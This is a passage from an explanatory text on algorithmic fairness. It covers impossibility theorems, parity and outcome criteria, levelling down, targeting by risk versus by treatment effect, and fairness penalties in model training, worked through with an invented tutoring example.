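Retraining cannot remove the difference in false positive rates while precision and the false negative rate stay equal across groups. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants.

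*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a matching result for scores. It replaces equal error rates with two "balance" conditions. The average score among people who would fail must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score among people who would pass. When prevalence differs between the groups, no imperfect score can meet both conditions and also be calibrated within each group.

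The conflict extends to a third requirement, that scores have the same distribution in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that when prevalence differs, no score can meet this requirement and also mean the same thing in both groups. A score with the same distribution in both groups can also have equal error rates at every threshold, but only if it gives no information about who will fail.

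### Exceptions and approximate versions

The conflict disappears if prevalence is equal in both groups. It also disappears if prediction is perfect, because the false positive rate is then zero in both groups. For flags, but not for scores, 100% precision is enough to remove the conflict, even if the model misses some people.

Prevalence is not always fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, study cases where people choose how to behave, such as whether to comply with a rule, knowing that an algorithm will classify them. In their design, the institution first randomises some decisions so that error rates match across groups. It then adjusts rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often, which makes precision match too. The drawback is that two people who receive the same decision may face different rewards or penalties. The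 design also can't help with outcomes that people have little control over.

Exact equality is also a stricter standard than most institutions need. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, find that small tolerances allow many models to come close to equality on precision and both error rates at once, even when prevalence differs moderately. Suppose prevalences are 50% and 40%, and the school tolerates differences of up to 5 points. It could accept these rates:

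| | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| False negative rate | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| False positive rate | 25.6% | 23.3% |

If the second prevalence were 30%, the same precision and false negative rates would leave a gap of 10.6 points between the false positive rates. In experiments on five real datasets, Bell and colleagues also found that more models can be acceptable when there are fewer places to hand out. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that approximate fairness requires either nearly equal prevalence or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem concerns what happens as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, and a tolerance of 5 points is large enough to allow for unequal prevalence and imperfect prediction.

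How much unfairness must remain? Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give an exact answer for scores that are calibrated over the whole population:

$$\text{imbalance} + \text{miscalibration} = \text{MSE}\times\big[P(B\mid F=1)-P(B\mid F=0)\big].$$

Imbalance is a weighted average of the gaps that must be zero under Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. Miscalibration is a weighted average of the difference in failure rates between students from B and students from A who have the same score. MSE is the mean squared error of the scores, and the bracket measures how much more common B's students are among those who would fail.

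In the invented course, the bracketed term is 0.097. The scores of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B have an MSE of 0.246, so the total is 0.0238, all of it imbalance. If the school instead gives everybody a score of 0.54, the imbalance disappears, but students with that score have a 50% chance of failing in A and a 60% chance in B. The total rises slightly, to 0.0240, because the scores are less accurate. Elzayn and Goldin likewise found in the COMPAS data that miscalibration and the total both grew as they increased a penalty on imbalance.

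More accurate predictions therefore reduce the total, but a small total does not guarantee fairness, because disparities in opposite directions cancel out. The link to accuracy also weakens when the outcome has more than two possible values. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example that can be restated using exam marks spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose a model is given only whether each student will score above 50, and predicts 75 for those who will and 25 for those who won't. If one group makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but membership is otherwise unrelated to marks, the model is calibrated and balanced in both groups even though its predictions are imperfect.

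Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever two groups' data differ, a model can pass every fairness test on any finite list and still fail one that is not on the list. A model that satisfies equalised odds, for example, may still fail other fairness criteria.

Nor do any of these criteria refer to what tutoring does.

### Criteria for decisions

Treatment parity requires each group to receive the treatment at the same rate:

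$$P(D=1\mid G=A)=P(D=1\mid G=B).$$

Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, illustrate the appeal of giving different groups access to the same treatments with an example of two programmes for unemployed people. If women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses, a rule that maximises employment sends all women to vocational training and all men to computer courses. Someone who wants both sexes to have access to both programmes would object, even though each sex gets the programme that helps it more on average.

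Conditional treatment parity requires equal rates only among people who match on some legitimate factor $L$:

$$P(D=1\mid L=l,G=A)=P(D=1\mid L=l,G=B)\quad\text{for every } l.$$

What this criterion permits depends heavily on the choice of $L$. If $L$ is response type, a school may tutor strong responders more often than weak ones, as long as it tutors each type at the same rate in both groups. A will then get more tutoring because it has more strong responders. At the extreme, $L$ contains everything in the records except group membership. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this version "equal opportunity", which is easy to confuse with the criterion of the same name about true positive rates.

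Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar treatment. It needs no groups, but someone has to decide which people count as similar.

Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same decision if she had belonged to another group. In Bian and colleagues' example, Nancy scores 59 on an admissions test. If she had been male, other things in her life would have gone differently and she would have scored 50. The criterion therefore requires that Nancy have the same chance of admission with her 59 as she would have had as a man with a 50. If higher scores improve a man's chances, a real man who scored 59 must then have a better chance than Nancy, which violates conditional parity among people with the same score.

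Nobody can observe the score Nancy would have if she were male. Bian and colleagues estimate such scores by assuming that each person's score is a group average plus a personal deviation. They then replace one group's average with the other's. Anyone who agrees with Holland that sex cannot be a treatment will doubt that there is such a score to estimate.

### Criteria for consequences

Outcome parity requires the groups to do equally well once the policy is in place. If $Y(D)$ is a student's result under the treatment the policy gives her, then

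$$E[Y(D)\mid G=A]=E[Y(D)\mid G=B].$$

A school could satisfy this by making the better-off group do worse. The max-min criterion gives no credit for that. It picks the policy with the best result for whichever group ends up worst off:

$$\max_{\text{policies}}\;\min_g\;E[Y(D)\mid G=g].$$

Equal access among those who would benefit means that a student who would pass only with a tutor has the same chance of getting one in either group:

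$$P(D=1\mid Y(1)>Y(0),G=A)=P(D=1\mid Y(1)>Y(0),G=B).$$

Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, extend the idea to everyone. With a pass-or-fail outcome, there are four kinds of student: those who pass with or without a tutor, those who fail with or without one, those who pass only with one, and those who pass only without one. Principal fairness requires treatment to be unrelated to group within each kind. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) tests whether giving judges a risk score makes their decisions fairer, measuring departures from principal fairness by the largest difference between groups within each kind.

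### Four policies for the invented course

The school has 2,000 tutoring places for 10,000 students. The table shows what happens if it pursues each of four goals and, subject to that goal, gains as many passes as it can:

| Goal | Places for A and B | Treatment rates, A and B | Extra passes | Pass rates, A and B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum effect | 2,000 and 0 | 33.3% and 0% | 600 | 60.0% and 40.0% | 20.0 |
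| Equal access among high responders | 1,600 and 400 | 26.7% and 10.0% | 580 | 58.0% and 42.5% | 15.5 |
| Treatment parity | 1,200 and 800 | 20.0% and 20.0% | 500 | 56.0% and 43.5% | 12.5 |
| Smallest gap in pass rates | 0 and 2,000 | 0% and 50.0% | 200 | 50.0% and 45.0% | 5.0 |

The second policy is the earlier lottery among all strong responders. Treatment parity results in 100 fewer passes because B has only 500 strong responders, so 300 of its 800 places go to students who gain 5 points each.

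The last policy is also the max-min choice, since B stays behind A whatever the school does. Even with 4,000 places, tutoring all of B and nobody in A would raise B's pass rate only to 47.5%, still below A's 50%. The school therefore cannot achieve full outcome parity without harming A.

### Who would have benefited

"High responders" in the table are students whose records predict a large effect, not necessarily students who would benefit. If tutoring never harms anyone, an effect of 0.30 means that 30% of A's high responders would pass because of a tutor, and the other 70% would get the same result either way. Among A's low responders, 10% would pass because of a tutor.

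Nobody can pick out those individuals. A trial can't even count them without a further assumption, as Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, prove. Here are two possible versions of 100 weak responders in A:

| | If tutoring harms nobody | If tutoring harms many |
|---|---|---|
| Pass either way | 50 | 10 |
| Pass only with a tutor | 10 | 50 |
| Pass only without a tutor | 0 | 40 |
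| Fail either way | 40 | 0 |
| **Passes if none has a tutor** | **50** | **50** |
| **Passes if all have a tutor** | **60** | **60** |

A trial shows only the last two rows, which are identical, so even a very large trial could not show whether 10 or 50 of these students would benefit. Without that number, the school can't calculate the share of students who would benefit that its policy reaches.

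The problem goes away under monotone treatment response, the assumption that tutoring never turns a pass into a fail. Every student who would benefit then adds exactly one pass, so the average effect equals the share who would benefit. Kallus and Zhou show that

$$P(D=1\mid Y(1)>Y(0),G=g)=\frac{P(D=1\mid G=g)\;E[\tau\mid D=1,G=g]}{E[\tau\mid G=g]},$$

where $\tau$ is the CATE. In words, the share reached is the number of extra passes the policy produces in a group, divided by the number that tutoring the whole group would produce. That denominator is 1,000 passes in A and 300 in B. The averages on the right are ordinary group effects, which a randomised trial can estimate.

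| Policy | Share reached in A | Share reached in B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum effect | 60.0% | 0% |
| Equal access among high responders | 48.0% | 33.3% |
| Treatment parity | 36.0% | 46.7% |
| Smallest gap in pass rates | 0% | 66.7% |

Treating high responders alike in both groups still favours A, because a larger share of the students who would benefit are weak responders in B than in A. To reach the same share of those who would benefit in each group, about 43%, the school would give about 1,430 places to A and 570 to B, and gain 557 passes.

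"Equal benefit" could also mean raising both pass rates by the same number of points. That takes 800 places for A and 1,200 for B, which raises each rate by 4 points but adds only 400 passes. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves more generally that criteria that all seem to require resources to be equally effective for every group can be incompatible if they measure benefit on different scales.

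#### If the treatment harms some people

No data can confirm that a treatment never harms anyone. Kallus and Zhou consider the assumption reasonable for interventions such as job training, which mostly help or do nothing, but they also calculate how much the answer could change if up to a fraction $b$ of people with any given record would be harmed. The assumption is less safe for AI tools, given the experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later did worse in an exam.

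Suppose the school finds 500 more places and tutors all 2,500 strong responders. The share reached could then lie anywhere in these ranges:

| Largest share harmed, $b$ | Share reached in A | Share reached in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| 5% | 50.0% to 63.6% | 26.3% to 46.2% |
| 10% | 42.9% to 66.7% | 19.2% to 50.0% |

With $b$ at 5%, the policy certainly reaches a larger share in A than in B, although the gap could be from 4 to 37 percentage points. With $b$ at 10%, the ranges overlap, so the policy might reach a larger share in B.

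Kallus and Zhou applied the method to a French trial of job training, using about 7,950 jobseekers in the public programme and the control group. Training raised employment by 2.3 percentage points on average. If it harmed nobody, about one person in 43 benefited. Even rare harm would change that number a lot, so the ranges were wide. For a rule that selects people by predicted effect, they found little or no disparity by nationality or gender in the share of people who would benefit that the rule reached. The rule seemed less likely to reach people over 26 who would benefit than younger people who would, by up to about 10 percentage points.

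### When equal treatment and equal outcomes can hold together

Bian and colleagues work out when a policy can treat two groups equally and also give them equal outcomes. They compare people who have the same recorded characteristics $x$ but belong to different groups. Let $\Delta_1(x)$ be A's lead over B in average results when both have tutors, and $\Delta_0(x)$ its lead when neither does. If the school tutors both with the same probability $q$, A's lead is

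$$q\,\Delta_1(x)+(1-q)\,\Delta_0(x).$$

This can equal zero only if $\Delta_1(x)$ and $\Delta_0(x)$ have opposite signs or one of them is zero. Bian and colleagues prove that a policy fair in both senses exists exactly when $\Delta_1(x)\,\Delta_0(x)\le 0$ for every $x$. At each $x$, the group that does worse without the treatment must do at least as well as the other group with it.

The invented course fails this test. Among both strong and weak responders, A's pass rate is 10 points higher than B's without tutors and 15 points higher with them, so equal treatment always leaves a gap of 10 to 15 points. If tutoring raised the pass rate of B's strong responders from 40% to 90%, they would go from 10 points behind A's to 10 points ahead. Tutoring half the strong responders in each group would then give those in both groups a pass rate of 65%. No other share would equalize the rates, so a fair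 policy would have to tutor exactly half the strong responders, whatever the school's budget.

Equal outcomes are easier to achieve when no other fairness criterion has to be met. For a treatment that helps both groups, Bian and colleagues' condition for equal outcomes is that the worse-off group does at least as well with the treatment as the better-off group does without it. In the original course, B's strong responders pass 65% of the time with tutors and A's strong responders pass 50% of the time without them, so tutoring all of B's strong responders and half of A's gives both a 65% pass rate. B's weak responders pass 45% of the time even with tutors, so no policy can make their pass rate equal to that of A's weak responders.

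These conditions apply at every value of $x$. A school that compared only overall averages would have more freedom, because it could choose different kinds of student in each group. Even so, in the invented course, equal overall treatment rates would leave a gap in pass rates of at least 8.1 points. To reach that minimum, the school would have to tutor all of B's strong responders and give A's places only to students who gain little.

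## Whether to aim for parity, need or total benefit

No policy for the invented course can satisfy every fairness criterion, so the school has to decide what it wants the tutoring to achieve. It could give both groups equal access, give priority to the students most likely to fail, or help as many students as possible pass the course. People who defend different aims disagree partly about values and partly about facts, such as how reliable the records are.

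### Arguments for parity

The policy that adds the most passes gives nobody in group B a tutor, not even the strong responders. Defenders of treatment parity object that both groups have a claim on a public service, and that B's students shouldn't lose that claim because some students in A would gain slightly more.

Supporters of parity also distrust the data, because past discrimination and badly designed equipment can distort the outcomes a model learns from. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. During the COVID-19 pandemic, these devices overestimated oxygen levels in patients with darker skin, which delayed their treatment. A model trained on such readings would reproduce the error. Comparing how often each group receives treatment doesn't require the readings.

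Treatment parity is also easy to check, because an outsider only has to count who got the treatment. Equal opportunity is harder to check because, as Card and Smith (2020) point out in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, it requires knowing the true outcome for everybody, including the people the rule turned down.

These arguments have limits. In the invented course, treatment parity reduces the number of passes by 100. The school also still needs trustworthy data, because it uses its records to choose students within each group. And the number of places doesn't measure whether they helped. If the school gave all of B's places to weak responders, it would still satisfy treatment parity, but B would gain 40 passes instead of 140.

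### Judging a rule by its results

Consequentialists hold that only outcomes matter morally, so they judge a fairness rule by what it does to people. Card and Smith criticise the usual criteria on this basis. Some criteria, such as individual fairness, restrict which policies are acceptable regardless of their results. Others cover only the immediate results for the people directly subject to the decision. For example, a bank can meet a requirement for equal loan approval rates whether its loans open up credit to people whom banks had long excluded or leave some of them with debts they can't repay.

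Card and Smith also acknowledge problems with consequentialism. Long-term results are hard to predict, and there is no agreed way to compare different people's welfare. Simply adding up welfare treats a very unequal society as no worse than an equal one with the same total. They conclude that what to value is a political choice. The school faces this choice too. If it maximises passes, it has decided that a pass is worth the same in either group and that nothing else counts.

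A consequentialist can still support parity. Rule consequentialists recommend following the general rules that lead to the best results, partly because people are bad at working out the best action case by case. If officials estimate effects poorly, or would skew the estimates to favour some applicants, a simple parity rule might do more good than trying to maximise benefit, though that is an empirical question.

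### Criteria that waste places

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, prove that several fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that a wide range of decision-makers would all reject. In their framework, a fixed budget limits the share of people that a policy can treat. Each decision-maker places a value $u(x)$ on treating a person with characteristics $x$. In their main example, college admissions,

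$$u(x) = E[Y(1)\mid X=x] + v\cdot \mathbf{1}\{x\text{ is in the target group}\},$$

where $Y(1)$ is 1 if the applicant would graduate if admitted and 0 otherwise, and $v\ge 0$ is the extra value of admitting someone from an underrepresented group. The decision-makers may disagree about $v$. But they must agree on whether treating any given person is worthwhile, and on how to rank people within each group. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if all of them would prefer some other policy that fits the same budget.

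Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that for almost every distribution of characteristics and outcomes, any policy that satisfies principal fairness, counterfactual fairness or a version of equalised odds based on $Y(1)$ is strongly Pareto dominated. For tutoring, this version of equalised odds requires that among students who would pass with a tutor, the same share get one in each group, and that the same holds among students who would fail even with a tutor. Exceptions to the theorem exist but would arise only by an exact coincidence. The main technical assumption is that $u(x)$ varies continuously across people instead of bunching at a few values.

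Intuitively, an efficient policy for two groups sets a cut-off for each, because everyone agrees on the ranking within a group and would consider it wasteful to treat someone while passing over a higher-ranked member of the same group. The budget and the first requirement of equalised odds determine both cut-offs, so the second requirement would hold only by coincidence. Otherwise, the school has to abandon the cut-offs to satisfy it.

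The invented course has only four types of student, so it doesn't meet the continuity assumption, but the same thing happens there. Of all the policies that satisfy both requirements with 2,000 places, this one adds the most passes:

| Students | Number | Places |
|---|---|---|
| A, strong response | 2,000 | 953 |
| A, weak response | 4,000 | 284 |
| B, strong response | 500 | 500 |
| B, weak response | 3,500 | 263 |

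In both groups, 23.3% of the students who would pass with a tutor get one, as do 15.2% of those who would fail anyway. The policy adds about 453 passes, but it tutors 284 weak responders in A while 1,047 strong responders in A get no tutor. Moving those 284 places to strong responders in A would add another 57 passes and leave each group with the same number of places. The school could also move a few of the places to B and still have more passes than under the current policy. With about 1,390 places instead of 2,000, the school could meet both requirements without this waste, but "almost every" rules out that kind of coincidence.

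Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive. Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants and found that the criterion required a lottery in which everyone had the same chance of admission. Under the criterion, an applicant's chance must equal the average chance of all the people she might have been in the other group. If she might have had any test score there, that average includes everyone in the other group. If she also has the best chance of any applicant, the average can equal hers only if everyone in the other group has exactly the same chance as she does. The same argument gives everyone else in the pool that chance too.

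This result depends on how group membership affects scores. If changing an applicant's group would shift every score by the same amount, the college could use two cut-offs that differ by that amount. Bian and colleagues make this kind of assumption when they estimate what Nancy would have scored as a man, so their method avoids the lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues think constant shifts are rare in practice.

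The theorem does not apply to treatment parity, which imposes only one requirement. The school can meet it by using a cut-off in each group. This policy adds 500 passes, and the school couldn't add more without taking places from B, so someone who cares enough about places for B could reasonably choose this policy. Another criterion, counterfactual predictive parity, requires that the people turned down in each group would have succeeded at the same rate if treated. An efficient policy can also satisfy this criterion, although not in the admissions example.

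The theorem also doesn't refute the view that equal treatment matters for its own sake. It covers decision-makers who care about results and about who gets places, not those who would accept worse results to treat people equally. It doesn't establish how large the loss from imposing a criterion is, and that loss could be tiny. "Dominated" refers to decision-makers' preferences, so individuals can still be worse off under the better policy, as the 284 weak responders in A would be.

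Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraints and include any preference for diversity in the objective. They acknowledge that this requires good estimates of each decision's effects and a way to find out what people value.

### Making one group worse off

Suppose the school can again give everyone an AI tutor, and that 66.7% of group A and 47.5% of group B then pass. Withholding the tutor from everyone in A would shrink the gap from 19.2 points to 2.5, but a thousand more students in A would fail and nobody in B would benefit. A school that judged policies only by the gap in pass rates would count this as an improvement.

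Philosophers call this levelling down, and Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that it is common in machine learning. They imagine a screening system that misses more cancers among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can narrow the gap by flagging more Black patients until the added false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by missing more cancers among white patients, which helps no Black patient.

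Standard methods look for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality constraint. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, and every group has some of these. The methods therefore often raise the rate in the disadvantaged group and lower it in the other until the two rates are equal.

Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, they then replaced the equality constraint with a minimum rate of positive decisions for every group. Women's rate rose to match men's, and men's rate did not fall. So parity had not required the men's earlier loss, although avoiding it made the model less accurate overall. The paper also cites work on computer vision by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods reduced average recall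 (the true positive rate) in every group.

The Adult experiment treats positive decisions as a benefit that can be given without limit, which fits cancer warnings better than jobs or tutoring. With only 2,000 tutors, the school can't give more places to B without taking some from A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses that a fixed budget makes unavoidable from losses that a fairness method adds. Moving 800 places from A to B is redistribution, because students in B gain from A's loss, though people may still object to the 100 lost passes.

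Levelling down also happens outside benchmarks. Meta agreed in a legal settlement to show certain ads more evenly across groups. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system reduced the measured disparities but also raised advertisers' costs, so people saw fewer ads for opportunities. The settlement's metrics did not require the total number of ads to stay the same.

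#### Replies to the objection

Most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that withholding the AI tutor from A makes the school more equal but is still wrong, because the harm is much greater than the gain in equality. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that this answers the objection to egalitarian philosophy. But they criticize developers who measure only the gap for acting as if equality were the only value, usually without having chosen that view.

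Sometimes the better-off group's advantage is itself the problem. American colleges have historically spent far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's, and most couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so equal funding may require some cut to the men's budget. Similarly, if employers hire only the students with the best results, extra tutoring for group A can leave group B worse off even though no student in B does worse in the course. Medical diagnosis is different, because detecting a white patient's cancer takes nothing from a Black patient.

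The purpose of levelling down matters too. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid integrating them. Benton County, Oregon, was trying to end an exclusion when it stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state settled whether same-sex couples could marry. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could likewise hold back a model that works badly for one group to force improvements. That is easier to justify if it is temporary and the model can realistically be improved.

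A designer can also keep an equality criterion and add a safeguard. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a minimum level for each group to prevent levelling down. This works only if the minimum is high enough. If the school set A's minimum at 66.7%, it could not withhold the AI tutor, but at 50% it could. The safeguard also has to be an absolute level. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns that a criterion based on the share of each group above a threshold can still allow levelling down, because a policy might meet it by lowering that share in every group.

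### Need or benefit

Many agencies help the people with the highest baseline risk. In the invented course, this rule would give all 2,000 places to B. Since B's students can't be ranked by risk, the school would have to choose among them by lottery and would gain about 150 passes instead of 600.

Targeting risk is practical for agencies because they can predict it from ordinary records, whereas estimating treatment effects usually takes a trial. Liu and colleagues add that putting the neediest first may fit people's ideas of who deserves help, but they want agencies to state that aim openly so others can debate it. Need can also be hard to measure. Many American cities ranked homeless people for housing using an hour-long interview about their vulnerability. Evaluations suggested that the resulting score missed some people's vulnerability, and its developer eventually announced that cities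 should stop using it.

#### Evidence from five trials

Sharma and Wilder compared targeting by risk with targeting by estimated effect in their five randomised trials. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to benefit somewhat more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain. The job-training trial showed no trend.

With the characteristics recorded in the trials, effect-based targeting was significantly better only in the trial of smaller school classes. In the other four, the confidence intervals overlapped. Sharma and Wilder then simulated a model with much better information by ranking people by their doubly robust scores, which depend on each person's actual outcome. With these rankings, effect-based targeting produced a significantly larger total benefit in all five trials.

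This simulation probably exaggerates the advantage, because the scores reflect luck as well as real effects. For example, among the weak responders in A, untutored students who happened to fail got the highest scores. Sharma and Wilder had to evaluate the ranking with the same people's outcomes, so some of that luck counts as benefit. Ranking people by their true effects must maximise the total benefit, so only the size of the advantage is in doubt.

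The size matters when a planner cares about inequality. Sharma and Wilder gave more weight to people at higher risk and looked for the weight at which risk-based targeting did better. The table below shows how much more a planner would have to value a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk than the same gain for someone at the 25th. For these results, Sharma and Wilder used the recorded characteristics and removed 5% of the data in a way that biased the estimated effects, as imperfect observational records might.

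| Trial | Weight at which risk-based targeting wins |
|---|---|
| Grants to very poor families | 1 (no extra weight needed) |
| Liquorice for sore throats | 1 (no extra weight needed) |
| Acupuncture for headaches | 5.8 |
| Smaller school classes | 12 |
| Job training | None found below 100 |

In the simulation with better information, no weight below 100 was enough in any of the five trials. Sharma and Wilder conclude that when effect-based targeting works at all, only a planner with quite extreme preferences would reject it. The table supports this for three of the trials, though the estimates are noisy. In the other two, planners using the recorded characteristics had no reason to prefer estimated effects in the first place.

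Sharma and Wilder also found that targeting based on biased estimates of effects often worked better than targeting based on risk in the simulation, even after they had removed much more of the data. They suggest that large administrative datasets may therefore be more useful than people think. That conclusion needs testing with ordinary predictions, since it relies on the same scores.

#### Reminders about financial aid

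A much larger experiment shows that targeting people by risk can be worse than choosing them at random. American students have to reapply for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, researchers randomly chose students at community colleges in New York to receive texts and emails reminding them to reapply. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2024) analyses the results for over 53,000 students. The reminders raised the share who met a recommended deadline by 6.4 percentage points in 2017 and 12.1 in 2018.

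They then used the 2017 data to estimate what would have happened if the colleges had reminded only half the students:

| Who gets a reminder | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| Random half | 50% |
| Largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects according to a simpler model | 75% |

The simpler model first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder adds the same amount, $\beta$, to every student's log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, so the effect is largest for students whose chance was already near 50%. If $\beta$ were 0.3, a student with a 50% chance of applying would gain 7.4 percentage points, one with a 10% chance would gain 3.0, and one with a 90% chance would gain 2.4. Athey and colleagues think the simple assumption helped because the causal forest's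 estimates were noisy, even with so many students.

Many of the students least likely to apply may have had problems that a text message couldn't solve. For instance, the reminders worked less well for students who had dropped out before receiving them. Athey and colleagues suggest that the reminders mainly helped students who were already close to applying.

Colleges still have reason to help the students least likely to apply. Reminders cost little, and there was no sign that they put anyone off, so a college could send them to everybody and save its advisers' time for students who need more help. The experiment also measured whether students applied by a deadline, and missing it may harm a poor student more than a rich one. The experiment shows that reminders were a bad way to help the students at highest risk, but a different intervention might work well for them.

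#### Priority for the worst off

Prioritarians believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Card and Smith reach a similar conclusion from diminishing marginal utility, the idea that the same amount of money or help usually improves a poor person's life more than a rich person's. Some people go further and believe that people in need have a claim to help, even if others would benefit more. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison doesn't address this view, and that someone who holds it might prefer to target people directly by their vulnerability.

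Prioritarianism itself does not imply risk-based targeting. Suppose the school values each extra pass in B at $w$ times an extra pass in A. B's strong responders should come before A's if

$$0.25\,w > 0.30, \qquad\text{or } w > 1.2.$$

B's weak responders should come before A's strong responders only if $0.05\,w>0.30$, or $w>6$. For any weight between 1.2 and 6, the school should give 500 places to B's strong responders and 1,500 to A's. That adds 575 passes, 25 below the maximum, whereas targeting by risk alone would fall 450 short of it. So a school with a moderate preference for the worse-off group should still estimate treatment effects.

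Someone who believes that need creates a claim would object to this calculation, because it still ranks A's students above most of B's on the grounds that they gain more. The disagreement is hardest to resolve when an intervention does little for the people who need help most. In the Niger example, sending mobile payments to households without phone coverage would respect their claim but do them little good, so it may be better to pay them in cash.

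### Choosing the outcome

Changing the outcome a model predicts can do more for a disadvantaged group than changing the fairness criterion. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. It predicted each patient's future healthcare costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. But less money was spent on Black patients, partly because they had less access to care, so they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

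*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports that correcting this disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that the researchers reduced the bias by 84% when they stopped using cost alone as the prediction target.

If the software had predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, it could have met most of the fairness criteria for predictions while still underestimating how ill Black patients were. Effect-based targeting would have carried a risk too, because selecting the patients whose costs would fall most might have favoured those who already received expensive care.

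The case supports the parity advocates' distrust of data, since comparing treatment rates doesn't require the cost records. But equal treatment rates would still give Black patients too little help if they were sicker overall, and checking whether they were requires measuring illness.

Liu and colleagues point out that predicting costs was not simply careless, since health systems collect detailed cost data for billing and good measures of health are harder to get. Schools are in a similar position with pass rates. Tutoring might raise the marks of B's weak responders considerably but lift few of them over the pass mark, and a model that predicts only passes would rank those students last.

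## Adding a fairness penalty to a model's training loss

Once a school has decided what to predict and which fairness criterion to meet, it can build the criterion into the model's training. Training normally looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L$, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from what actually happened. A fairness penalty adds a second term:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta).$$

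Here $R$ measures a disparity between groups, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is the extra loss the school will accept to remove one unit of it. Suppose model 1 has a loss of 0.50 and its mean scores for two groups differ by 0.2, while model 2 has a loss of 0.52 and a gap of 0.1. If the penalty is the squared gap, the totals are

$$0.50+0.04\lambda \quad\text{and}\quad 0.52+0.01\lambda,$$

so model 2 wins once $\lambda$ exceeds $0.02/0.03$, or 0.67. If the penalty is the gap itself, model 2 wins once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. A value of $\lambda$ copied from another project therefore means little unless the loss, the penalty formula and the units are the same.

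### Why penalties use scores instead of decisions

The school cares about which students it flags, but most models can't learn from a penalty on flags. They learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the objective would change if each parameter moved slightly, then adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the objective. One adjustment might lower a student's predicted risk of failing from 58% to 57%. If the school flags everyone above 55%, she stays flagged, so the penalty's slope is zero and gives training no direction. Penalties therefore use the predicted risks, which change smoothly.

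But closing the gap in scores doesn't necessarily close the gap in decisions. In the invented course, the most accurate predictions are a 50% risk of failing for everyone in A and 60% for everyone in B. If the loss is the mean squared error and the penalty is the squared gap in mean scores, these predictions minimise the objective:

| $\lambda$ | Predicted risk in A | Predicted risk in B | Gap (points) | Flagged in A and B |
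|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 | 0% and 100% |
| 0.24 | 52.0% | 57.0% | 5.0 | 0% and 100% |
| 1 | 53.2% | 55.2% | 1.9 | 0% and 100% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 54.6% | 1.1 | 0% and 0% |

At $\lambda=1$, the penalty removes four fifths of the score gap, but the school still flags all of B and none of A. Just above $\lambda=1.2$, B's score drops below the threshold and the school flags nobody. If the school instead took the 2,000 students with the highest scores, it would choose only from B at any value of $\lambda$, because this penalty shrinks the gap but never fully removes it. The school can catch the problem by comparing flag rates at the threshold it will use.

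*FAIRRET* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) discusses a partial remedy, which is to steepen the S-shaped curve that models usually use to turn a raw score into a probability. A steeper curve pushes the probabilities used in the penalty towards 0 and 1, so that they resemble decisions. But a very steep curve is nearly flat at most people's scores, so the problem of zero slopes returns.

### Penalty formulas

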